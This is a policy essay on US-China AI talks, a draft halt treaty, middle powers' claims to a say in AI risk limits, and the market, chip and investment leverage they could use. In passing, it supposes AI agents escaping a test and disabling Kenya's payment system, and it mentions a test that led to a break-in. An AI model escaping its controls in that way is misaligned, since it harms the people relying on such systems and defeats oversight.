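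Other countries could join, raise concerns, request inspections and recommend amendments. The council could reject their recommendations and adopt amendments without their consent. A country that stayed out would lose access to large-scale AI hardware, and one that left would have to surrender or disable its large clusters. The United States and China would decide how much risk everyone should accept, and members would punish violations at home and help to find them abroad.

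Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic, arguing that the two countries would dominate any agreement anyway and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They also expect the council to admit other states with real leverage over AI development. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, so they sketch a gradual route in which the two governments would start with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

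### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the United States sending technical experts and China including political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

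In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding sets a red line on use, but it is a statement of principle with no inspections or penalties.

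Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks, and in September they met in Washington. The written result is a short passage in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The text doesn't specify when the channel will start, which incidents it covers or what information each side must share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

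Before the September talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the two sides to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). According to the fact sheet, the two countries settled one term and will both call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

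In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to discuss slowing frontier AI development. Trump ruled that out after the summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and most of what the public knows about their discussion of AI comes from officials. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)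 reports that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, but he described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says the two sides agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the same interview, he describes a narrower agreement that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A single drone strike would fall under the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The two versions therefore can't be checked against a text.

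None of these understandings sets a safety limit on building or releasing a model. The Lima statement and Bessent's account concern military use, and the incident channel would be used only after something had gone wrong.

### What each government says it wants

Trump's public position has changed several times. He dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", and before the September summit he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). The next day he announced the joint guardrails, explaining that superintelligence "may be too super".

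These statements are consistent if Trump opposes limits on American companies alone but would accept limits that also bind China. He may also be undecided. Outsiders can't tell which until the administration publishes a proposal.

The administration has acted more consistently to keep the American lead in computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence.

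China already limits AI at home, but mainly when companies release it to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. The measures also control political content. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they wouldn't have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to a February 2026 column in Mint, Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, but the government leaves little room for public debate about risk.

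China officially favours wider international institutions. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. When Trump called his meeting with Xi in October 2025 a "G-2", a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed cooperation between the two countries but said China would keep working with others to uphold multilateralism (The Telegraph India's *China welcomes Trump’s ‘G-2’ remark*). The United States has been less enthusiastic about large forums. It took part only at working level in one international AI meeting in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China may prefer wider forums because it expects to win more votes there, but it has not publicly asked to run AI governance with the United States alone.

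### Each country as the other's excuse

A politician in either country can reject a limit by pointing to the other's speed, which the Mint column calls an "alibi". Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei, who wants binding limits, also cites authoritarian rivals as a reason to reject a pause.

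The best reply is that an agreement would remove the excuse, as the fine did for the two competing companies in the earlier example. Nobody can fine the United States and China, but each can threaten to resume development if it catches the other cheating. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty on roughly that basis, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and neither government has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.

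Some limits would also be easier for the leading country to accept than others. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. A 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes, applied to both countries, would probably preserve most of that lead. A cap on training at 10^24 operations would bring both countries to the same ceiling, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American advantage. China would prefer the cap, since a shared delay could keep it behind indefinitely. A deal might need both, such as a waiting period now and a shared ceiling once models reach an agreed level of ability.

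### Harms outside the two countries

The agreements so far concern nuclear weapons, military operations and AI incidents. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, and Miailhe describes an agenda of financial stability and misuse by malign actors. People elsewhere have other worries, and the Mint column lists fake nude images of women and girls and reports that link chatbots to teenage suicides. Governments may not put safety first. In consultations before the summer meeting that Brookings describes, they ranked help with building their own AI capacity highest, while most other groups ranked safety highest.

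The incident channel shows how a bilateral arrangement can leave out other countries affected by an incident. If AI agents belonging to an American company escaped from a test and shut down Kenya's mobile payment system, American officials might use the channel to tell the Chinese government that the shutdown was an accident, not an attack on Chinese firms in Kenya. The published text would not oblige either government to tell the Kenyan government.

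There is still a good case for keeping the talks narrow. A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends starting with specific risks that both countries clearly share. The scholar also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A direct channel could reduce that danger even if it did nothing else. Kenya can ban fake nude images or set rules for chatbots without waiting for a summit, and a US-Chinese limit that stopped the most dangerous training runs would protect Kenyans too.

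That defence is convincing for harms a country can police within its own borders, but not for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because American and Chinese officials may have no data on how well a poorer country could withstand an attack.

### Access as a means of pressure

Control over chips and models gives the two countries power over everyone who depends on them. The American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. The November chip rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An Indonesian company therefore needs a licence from Washington that an American competitor in Indonesia doesn't. Trump has also said he won't allow American companies to build data centres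 abroad. If he carries this out, the same countries could also lose the option of using American-owned data centres on their own soil.

China has used its dominance of rare earth processing in a similar way. Manufacturers need rare earths for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 China threatened to restrict supplies to the United States and its allies. It suspended the strictest controls for a year as part of a trade deal (Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*).

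Some of this control has a legitimate purpose. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Inspectors can't monitor chips that have disappeared, so any agreement on training limits would need some control over chip sales to third countries. Both governments can already cut off supplies without a treaty. A good treaty might restrain them by listing the conditions for refusing access and giving the affected country a right to reply.

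But a treaty could also make the pressure harder to escape. At present, a country that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones. Its options for hardware are worse. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the two governments decided together who could have AI, a country they refused could no longer turn to Chinese models either. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member complain that another has misused its power to enforce the treaty, but the complaint goes to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would hold vetoes.

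### If relations break down

The Geneva channel ended after the American government changed in January 2025. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the United States had staffed it. China had also treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so a quarrel over another subject could easily interrupt them. Several subjects could cause such a quarrel. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, China has threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule, and the two governments still disagree over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

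The present arrangement also depends on Trump and Xi personally, and Trump has about two years left in office. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would get along while the two of them stayed in power, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long agreement. If a two-country treaty had a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades.

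Treaties between rivals can last for decades. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, and ended only after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Adding more countries to an AI treaty would not force the United States or China to stay in it. If the United States left, the remaining members could not stop a company from training a model in Texas.

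They could still keep the inspectors employed, maintain the register of chips and share incident reports until the United States came back. Under the draft, either of the two governments could prevent this by refusing to approve the next budget.

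## Why other countries claim a say

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, most members would have to obey limits that only the United States and China could change. People who object to arrangements like this give two reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first is that most of the people who bear the risk live outside the two leading countries and have a right to a say in how much risk is acceptable. The second, more practical reason is that governments outside the race can host talks, test models and propose rules without seeming to want to hold back a competitor.

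Either reason could hold without the other. Kenyans could have a right to a voice even if their government could not change anything, and Switzerland could be a useful host for talks without the Swiss having any special right to be heard.

### Bearing the risk without a vote

The argument from exposure has three premises:

1. Frontier models built in the United States and China could seriously harm people in any country.
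2. People whom a decision exposes to serious harm should have a voice in it.
3. Nearly four in five people live outside those two countries, and neither government answers to them.

If all three are true, other countries should have a voice in setting the limits.

Anthropic's Mythos illustrates the first premise. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which hospitals in Brazil use as much as hospitals in Boston. The company therefore first gave Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems. These included 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that the first list had no company or government from outside the United States. Winter-Levy's *How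 Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) recounts that Anthropic later extended access to fifteen partner countries, but the American export order cut them off less than two weeks later. Foreign governments had no say in who could look for the flaws first, although a repair by an American software company also protects its customers abroad.

An American agency could neglect foreigners without any ill will. Suppose that a model would cause 1,000 deaths, spread evenly over the world's population, and that a $1 billion safeguard would prevent them all. If the agency values a life at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $10 billion and the agency should require it. But only about 4 percent of the world's people are American. An agency that counted only the 40 or so American lives would value the safeguard at $400 million and reject it. (Apart from the population share, the figures are invented.)

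The result would be different for a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because the American deaths alone would justify almost any safeguard. The argument from exposure is therefore weaker for the most extreme risks than for risks that fall unevenly, such as attacks on old software that poorer hospitals can't afford to replace.

Exposure also doesn't give a government a veto over foreign models, just as living beside a public road doesn't give a householder the right to stop the lorries. A dispute between Canada and the United States shows what a lesser right can look like. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and imposed rules on the smelter's emissions. The farmers could not close the smelter, but Canada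 no longer decided alone how much smoke reached them. For AI, a comparable right might mean prompt warning of incidents, a chance to submit evidence before a release, or seats on the body that decides how much risk is acceptable. People who accept all three premises can still disagree about which of these is enough.

A harder problem is that governments that get a say may not use it to ask for safety. After the June export order, French president Emmanuel Macron and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney complained about losing access to American models, not about the models' risks. Macron argued that nobody would pay for American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Many advisers to middle powers have the same priorities. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* makes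 guaranteed access to frontier models the first step for its proposed group of countries. Wired-GOV's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* says Britain and Canada should concentrate on spreading AI through their economies, though it adds that people will accept this only if safety comes first.

If these governments had voted on the June order, they would probably have voted to lift it sooner. That doesn't refute the argument from exposure, because people with a right to a say, including Americans, can use it to accept more risk. But anyone who wants to include other countries in order to get stricter limits is assuming those countries want them, and the evidence for that is mixed.

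### Outside the race

The argument from independence is that Washington and Beijing mistrust each other, but both may be more willing to attend meetings held by a country without a frontier developer, and to believe its test results, because it has less to gain from slowing either side down. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) argues that countries such as Italy, Brazil and South Korea can build coalitions without anyone accusing them of seeking dominance.

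Other countries seem to find it easier to bring the United States and China together than to get them to agree on safety limits. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and both powers signed the declaration. Later summits have achieved less. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* notes that the hosts dropped the word "safety" from the title after Bletchley. India held the February 2026 summit partly to present itself as a bridge between the two powers and everyone else, but the meeting ended with another non-binding declaration.

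Many middle powers are also less neutral than the argument requires. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada are American allies. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) gives middle powers the job of building safety rules but expects their alliances and their mistrust of Beijing to align them with Silicon Valley first. China would have little reason to treat such a group as a neutral mediator.

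France has a different conflict of interest. A cap on the largest training runs would hold back OpenAI while the French company Mistral caught up, so an American official could reasonably wonder whether France had proposed it for safety or to help Mistral. The most credible hosts have no ambition to build frontier models and no close alliance with either side. Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in June 2027, comes close. Few other countries that fit this description could afford to test frontier models.

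### Carney's call and the doubts about it

Most of the recent talk about middle powers goes back to a speech that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Carney (2026), *Davos 2026*, describes a "rupture" in the world order, with great powers using tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He argues that middle powers that negotiate alone with a much stronger country have to accept what they are offered and compete with each other to be the most obliging. He warns that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu", and wants middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems.

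In the speech's one sentence about cooperation on AI, Carney said Canada is working with like-minded democracies so that it won't have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the two superpowers and the giant cloud companies. His argument gives a third reason for countries to act together, which is to gain bargaining power. A coalition with plenty of bargaining power could still use it only to get cheaper chips, and not to influence safety limits.

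Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the *International AI Safety Report*, links bargaining power to safety. In New Delhi in February 2026, he told governments outside the two superpowers that it was up to them to unite and break the deadlock. In June, he told a meeting about the report at the British High Commission in Ottawa that Canada had much to gain from AI but also much to lose if others used it unsafely, maliciously or "simply to dominate us economically".

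BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the rest of the Ottawa discussion without names, as the meeting's rules required. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, but also said that the Davos speech had led to little. An advocate who had recently visited California said that staff at several frontier companies didn't trust the American government to act in good faith, so they wanted middle powers to step in. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it can't show how common the view is, but if it is accurate, some of the people who build the models accept the argument from independence.

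LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, make the most specific proposals. They want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU to make market access depend on safety requirements, share testing facilities, and set up a common system for reporting incidents. They also want them to bring agreed red lines to the Geneva summit. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr admit that agreement will be hard, but cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as areas where countries have managed to act together.

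The Indian foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan thinks such hopes are far too optimistic. In Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can’t Shape the Global Order* (2026), he accepts that middle powers can reduce their dependence on the great powers by working together, but argues that this gives them little influence over an order that the United States and China dominate. Gideon Rachman is similarly gloomy in his Straits Times column, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to deepen middle powers' already dangerous dependence on the two countries.

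There are a few counterexamples. *How to survive a predatory world order*, in Hindustan Times, recounts that when Trump threatened to take Greenland, European leaders backed Denmark and prepared trade measures, and Trump settled for a security pact. Financial markets had also reacted badly, so European unity may not have been the only reason. Defending an ally's territory is a simpler goal than deciding what an American company may train. The article gives more examples of weakness than of defiance.

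Middle powers want different things. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* doubts that they could share a common set of interests on diplomacy, security or trade. They include oil exporters and importers, and countries that fear Russia as well as countries that buy its weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) more usefully concludes that these differences will lead to shifting groups formed around particular tasks instead of one united front. Countries that disagree about Ukraine can still agree that a model should be independently tested before a hospital uses it. Norway and Finland have already got Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to sign a single call for controls on frontier models. Anton Leicht, a critic of current AI safety advocacy, would go further and appeal to each country's national interest rather than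 to global governance.

Mohan's criticism applies to the argument from independence and to Carney's argument about bargaining, which both depend on middle powers having an effect, but not to the argument from exposure. If Mohan is right, most of the world has a fair claim to a say but no way to enforce it.

### Joining an American-led group

A government that can't outvote Washington might still influence it from inside a shared group. On 17 June 2026, five days after the export order, Trump and the other leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with about a dozen technology executives at their summit in Evian, France. Amodei and Hassabis proposed a coalition led by the United States. Amodei wanted it to cover organised access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman proposed an international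 forum to set testing standards and analyse risks. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

That fits Carney's earlier statement that Canada would join different coalitions for different problems, though it may look odd given his warning in Davos against accepting a hegemon's terms. A few days earlier in Dublin, he had argued that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and that month Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada seems to want an alternative in the long run and access to American models in the meantime.

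The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use the most advanced American models (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that common standards could help other countries keep their access to frontier models (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin (*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

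Joining has considerable advantages. The United States can compel most of the leading developers, so a member that persuaded the US government to adopt a stricter threshold would change what those companies did. Members might also get test results early and learn about dangers before the public. But they would depend on the government they were trying to influence. Suppose Canadian testers find that a new American model exceeds the agreed threshold, and the US government approves it anyway. If Canada objected publicly, it might lose its place among the trusted partners and, with it, the model its banks use to defend against hackers.

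Pax Silica, the largest American-led group, deals with supply chains rather than safety limits. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Members work together on the minerals, chips and energy that AI requires, and some have described the group as a club whose members could control the choke points in chip production (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed the declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. The EU joined in June, after France had at first opposed it.

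In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI that they would have to choose sides. According to Business Today's *Can’t have both*, the draft said, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Reuters could not find out whether the State Department would send the letter.

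Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) credits Pax Silica with helping its members resist Chinese pressure and cooperate on chips, minerals and energy. But the Trump administration is highly transactional, and it has shaped the group around America's competition with China. The draft letter does not mention China, so an initiative unrelated to China could count as "duplicative". Brookings therefore advises middle powers to work within Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's, and alongside it where they need abilities of their own. It expects Washington to push back, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips.

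Brookings is mainly concerned with keeping middle powers able to choose their technology, but the same wording could cause trouble for a coalition on safety. If Japan, South Korea and the EU set up a joint testing body with stricter thresholds than Washington's, the State Department could call it duplicative and ask them to choose. An American-led group also does little to address either of the two main arguments, because it gives a voice only to the countries Washington invites and China would not regard it as independent.

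### Countries the label leaves out

Writers on middle powers usually pick countries that have something to bargain with. Capri's core group is European, with Australia, Canada and Japan in important roles and India as a possibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* separates middle powers from the least developed nations, which lack working bureaucracies and economies for AI to transform.

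Bargaining strength is a sensible test for joining a coalition that needs to put pressure on companies, but a poor test of who has a right to be heard. Nigeria has about forty times as many people as Norway but a smaller economy. If being exposed to AI's risks gives people a claim, Nigeria's claim is about forty times as large as Norway's. If a group of rich middle powers used this argument to gain a say and then excluded Nigeria, they would be treating it the way they accused the United States of treating them.

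According to Hindustan Times, Brazil, India and South Africa are unsure who gave Canada the authority to lead. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, describes how poorer states had to choose among plans made by others in July 2026. Within a fortnight, the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Hassabis published his plan for an American standards body, and Xi launched the new Chinese-led organisation. Pax Silica was already running. Schoemaker objects that a choice between blocs gives these states no part in designing the rules. A middle-power coalition would become another such bloc if it wrote its rules before inviting poorer countries to sign.

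Ian Bremmer (2026) of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argues that richer middle powers should care out of self-interest. He warns that if they do nothing, the United States and China will lock in deals on digital systems across the developing world, and other countries will find it much harder to check their dominance. At a session described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argued for a broader group in which middle powers and poorer states could pool their resources and market influence. The richer members could pay for testing, and all members could vote on how much risk was acceptable.

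### Two treaties without the strongest states

Canada has led a coalition like this before. In 1996, United Nations talks on landmines produced only modest restrictions, because the negotiators worked by consensus and any government could block stricter ones. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing country to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Delegates settled the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and pulled out when it didn't get them. Still, 122 countries signed the ban. Poor countries with minefields were prominent from the start, and Mozambique hosted the first meeting of the treaty's members.

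The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty, but its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The United States also hardly used the mines for two decades after the signing, though the treaty can't be the only reason, because the country had already stopped exporting them in 1992. Casualties have since risen again with newer wars, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia.

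In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. Nearly all of America's NATO allies stayed away too, and the Netherlands, which attended, voted against the treaty. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members. Some pension funds have since dropped their investments in nuclear weapons makers, and members have promised to help the victims of nuclear tests. But no state has given up a warhead because of the treaty, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017.

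The two treaties started with the same number of supporters, so numbers don't explain the difference. Many of the countries that signed the mine ban had mines to destroy, while those that signed the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. The strongest armies could also manage without anti-personnel mines, but nuclear-armed states consider their warheads essential to their survival.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Nuclear weapons | Training frontier models | Using AI models |
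|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it or has them | Dozens of countries | Nine countries | A few companies, mostly in two countries | People in almost every country |
| What willing countries can stop without the strongest | Their own mines | Very little | Very little | Uses within their borders |
| Importance to the strongest states | Limited | Very high | Very high | Depends on the use |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Often, from the victims | Tests yes, warheads rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

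Training a frontier model is much more like owning a nuclear weapon than like laying a mine. If sixty countries without a frontier developer banned training above some level of ability, every current training run would continue. Their ban might make continuing more embarrassing for American and Chinese companies, but judging by the nuclear treaty, embarrassment has little effect when a government thinks its security is at stake.

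Limits on how AI is used would work more like the mine ban. If the same sixty countries banned AI-assisted mass surveillance, the ban would bind sixty governments that might otherwise have used it. Companies would also have less reason to develop surveillance tools if they couldn't sell them in those countries. AI developers want customers almost everywhere, so even countries that train no AI models can withhold access to their markets. Opponents of nuclear weapons mostly lack that kind of leverage.

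AI limits would be harder to write than either treaty. People can identify a mine without a laboratory, and a complete ban doesn't have to separate safe mines from dangerous ones. A limit on AI models has to make that distinction, and the threshold will need revising as methods improve. The mine campaign also had photographs of children who had lost their legs, but if an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never find out which model it was.

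## What middle powers can use to influence AI developers

A country with no frontier AI developer can still stop foreign developers from selling there. A few also control things developers need, such as advanced chips, electricity and capital. Governments can use any of this leverage to ask for safer models, but one that uses its leverage to guarantee its own access to them may have little left to bargain for safety.

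### Customers

A market-access condition is a requirement a company must meet before it can sell in a country or bloc. Any government can impose one, but the EU is best placed to influence developers this way because it has about 450 million consumers under one set of rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to restrict or recall general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

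The conditions a middle power sets for selling AI in its market formally apply only to sales. But Leicht points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that if a developer can't afford to lose that market, and can meet a condition only by building its models differently, the condition in effect regulates development in California.

A government can also start by requiring an independent test of any model that its hospitals or tax offices buy. This is easier to introduce than a ban on sales, but developers have less revenue at stake. Both measures hurt local users, who get a model late or not at all, while criminals can often reach it through a foreign account.

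### Chips and chip-making equipment

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use.

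An embargo by Taiwan or South Korea would cut the supply of AI chips quickly. A Dutch embargo on new chipmaking machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have until they needed parts or repairs. Chips already in data centres would keep working under either embargo. Suppose a developer has one million chips and plans to add another million each year. After two years of a complete embargo, it would have one million chips instead of three million, but it could still train models as large as today's. An embargo could therefore slow future growth, but it would be a poor way to stop a particular model.

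MIRI, which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter countries that refused to join. That would be much easier if the United States joined the coalition, because American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud.

Supplying countries that restricted exports without the United States would lose some of their most valuable sales, and Taiwan would risk the American support it depends on against China. ASML's machines contain American components, which Washington could withhold in retaliation. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes Dutch export controls as a tempting act of desperation for a country that has already lost out on AI, even if they damage its economy. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, also warns that coercive export controls undermine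 the international arrangements that keep weapons technology from spreading.

This leverage may also not last. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make the resources needed to build superintelligence too small to monitor. If so, controlling the largest chip factories would matter less.

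### Sites, money and diplomatic support

American developers are short of sites for data centres and electricity to run them. In Asterisk, Leicht suggests that other countries offer sites, power, funding or political tolerance in return for exclusive access to the models that run there. He thinks the US government would find it hard to cancel such a deal, because it would be giving up computing power that somebody had already paid for.

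Of the middle powers, the United Arab Emirates has bargained most successfully with its capital and energy, which it used to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build giant data centres (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). Leicht credits its negotiators with getting Washington to change its chip export rules. But the Emirates bargained for chips and models, not for safety limits, and few other countries have as much spare money and power. Hosting the data centres also makes a country more dependent on the United States, which can stop the supply of new chips. If Trump keeps his promise not to let American companies build data centres abroad, no other country will be able to copy the deal.

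Any country with savings can invest in AI companies. An essay from the research group Forethought suggests that middle powers put billions or even trillions of dollars into leading AI companies once their shares are on the stock market, in return for guaranteed access. Anthropic's reported valuation is more than $900 billion, so a 5 percent stake would cost at least $45 billion and carry roughly 5 percent of the votes, assuming one vote per share. A government would have to buy when the company was raising new capital, because buying shares from other investors gives the company no money and leaves the government with little to bargain with. Investment could also weaken a government's commitment to safety, because a government that owns $45 billion of an AI company loses money when its own regulator delays a model.

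Middle powers can use diplomatic support to influence Washington rather than the developer. An ally can host military bases, vote with the United States in international bodies, or join the American supply-chain group, Pax Silica. In exchange, it could ask for a safety measure, such as a place for its own experts in American tests of new models. But this arrangement makes the ally less independent. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept the superpower's standards and give up a rival's technology.

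### When a threat works

Suppose a safety condition would cost a developer $5 billion a year (an invented figure) in delays and extra testing. If the developer believes it must comply or leave the market, it complies when its yearly profit from that market is more than $5 billion.

If complying with a request would cost a developer $5 billion, a country whose market is worth $1 billion to the developer could not get it to comply, because the developer would lose less by leaving. A bloc whose market is worth $20 billion could, because the developer would be $15 billion better off complying than leaving. The cost of the request matters as much as the size of the market. If prompt incident reports cost the developer only $50 million a year, the small country could get those on its own.

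A bloc of middle powers can threaten to shut a developer out of its market unless the developer meets a safety condition, but the developer may not believe the threat. For example, if exclusion would spare the bloc $10 billion in expected harm but cost its businesses and patients $30 billion in lost benefits, the bloc would back down, and a developer that expects this will refuse from the start. If a rival sold a nearly equal model that met the condition, the loss might fall to $3 billion, less than the harm avoided, and the threat would become believable.

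Washington can then add a cost of its own. Suppose it responds with tariffs that cost the bloc $15 billion a year.

| Situation | Harm avoided by exclusion ($bn) | Expected cost of exclusion ($bn) | What the bloc does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 10 | 30 | Backs down |
| A rival complies | 10 | 3 | Excludes the developer |
| A rival complies, tariffs certain | 10 | 3 + 15 = 18 | Backs down |
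| A rival complies, 1 in 3 chance of tariffs | 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Excludes the developer |

The bloc should hold firm only if it puts the chance of tariffs below 7 in 15, or about 47 percent. Washington can therefore weaken a foreign rule without imposing tariffs, as long as the bloc thinks they are about as likely as not.

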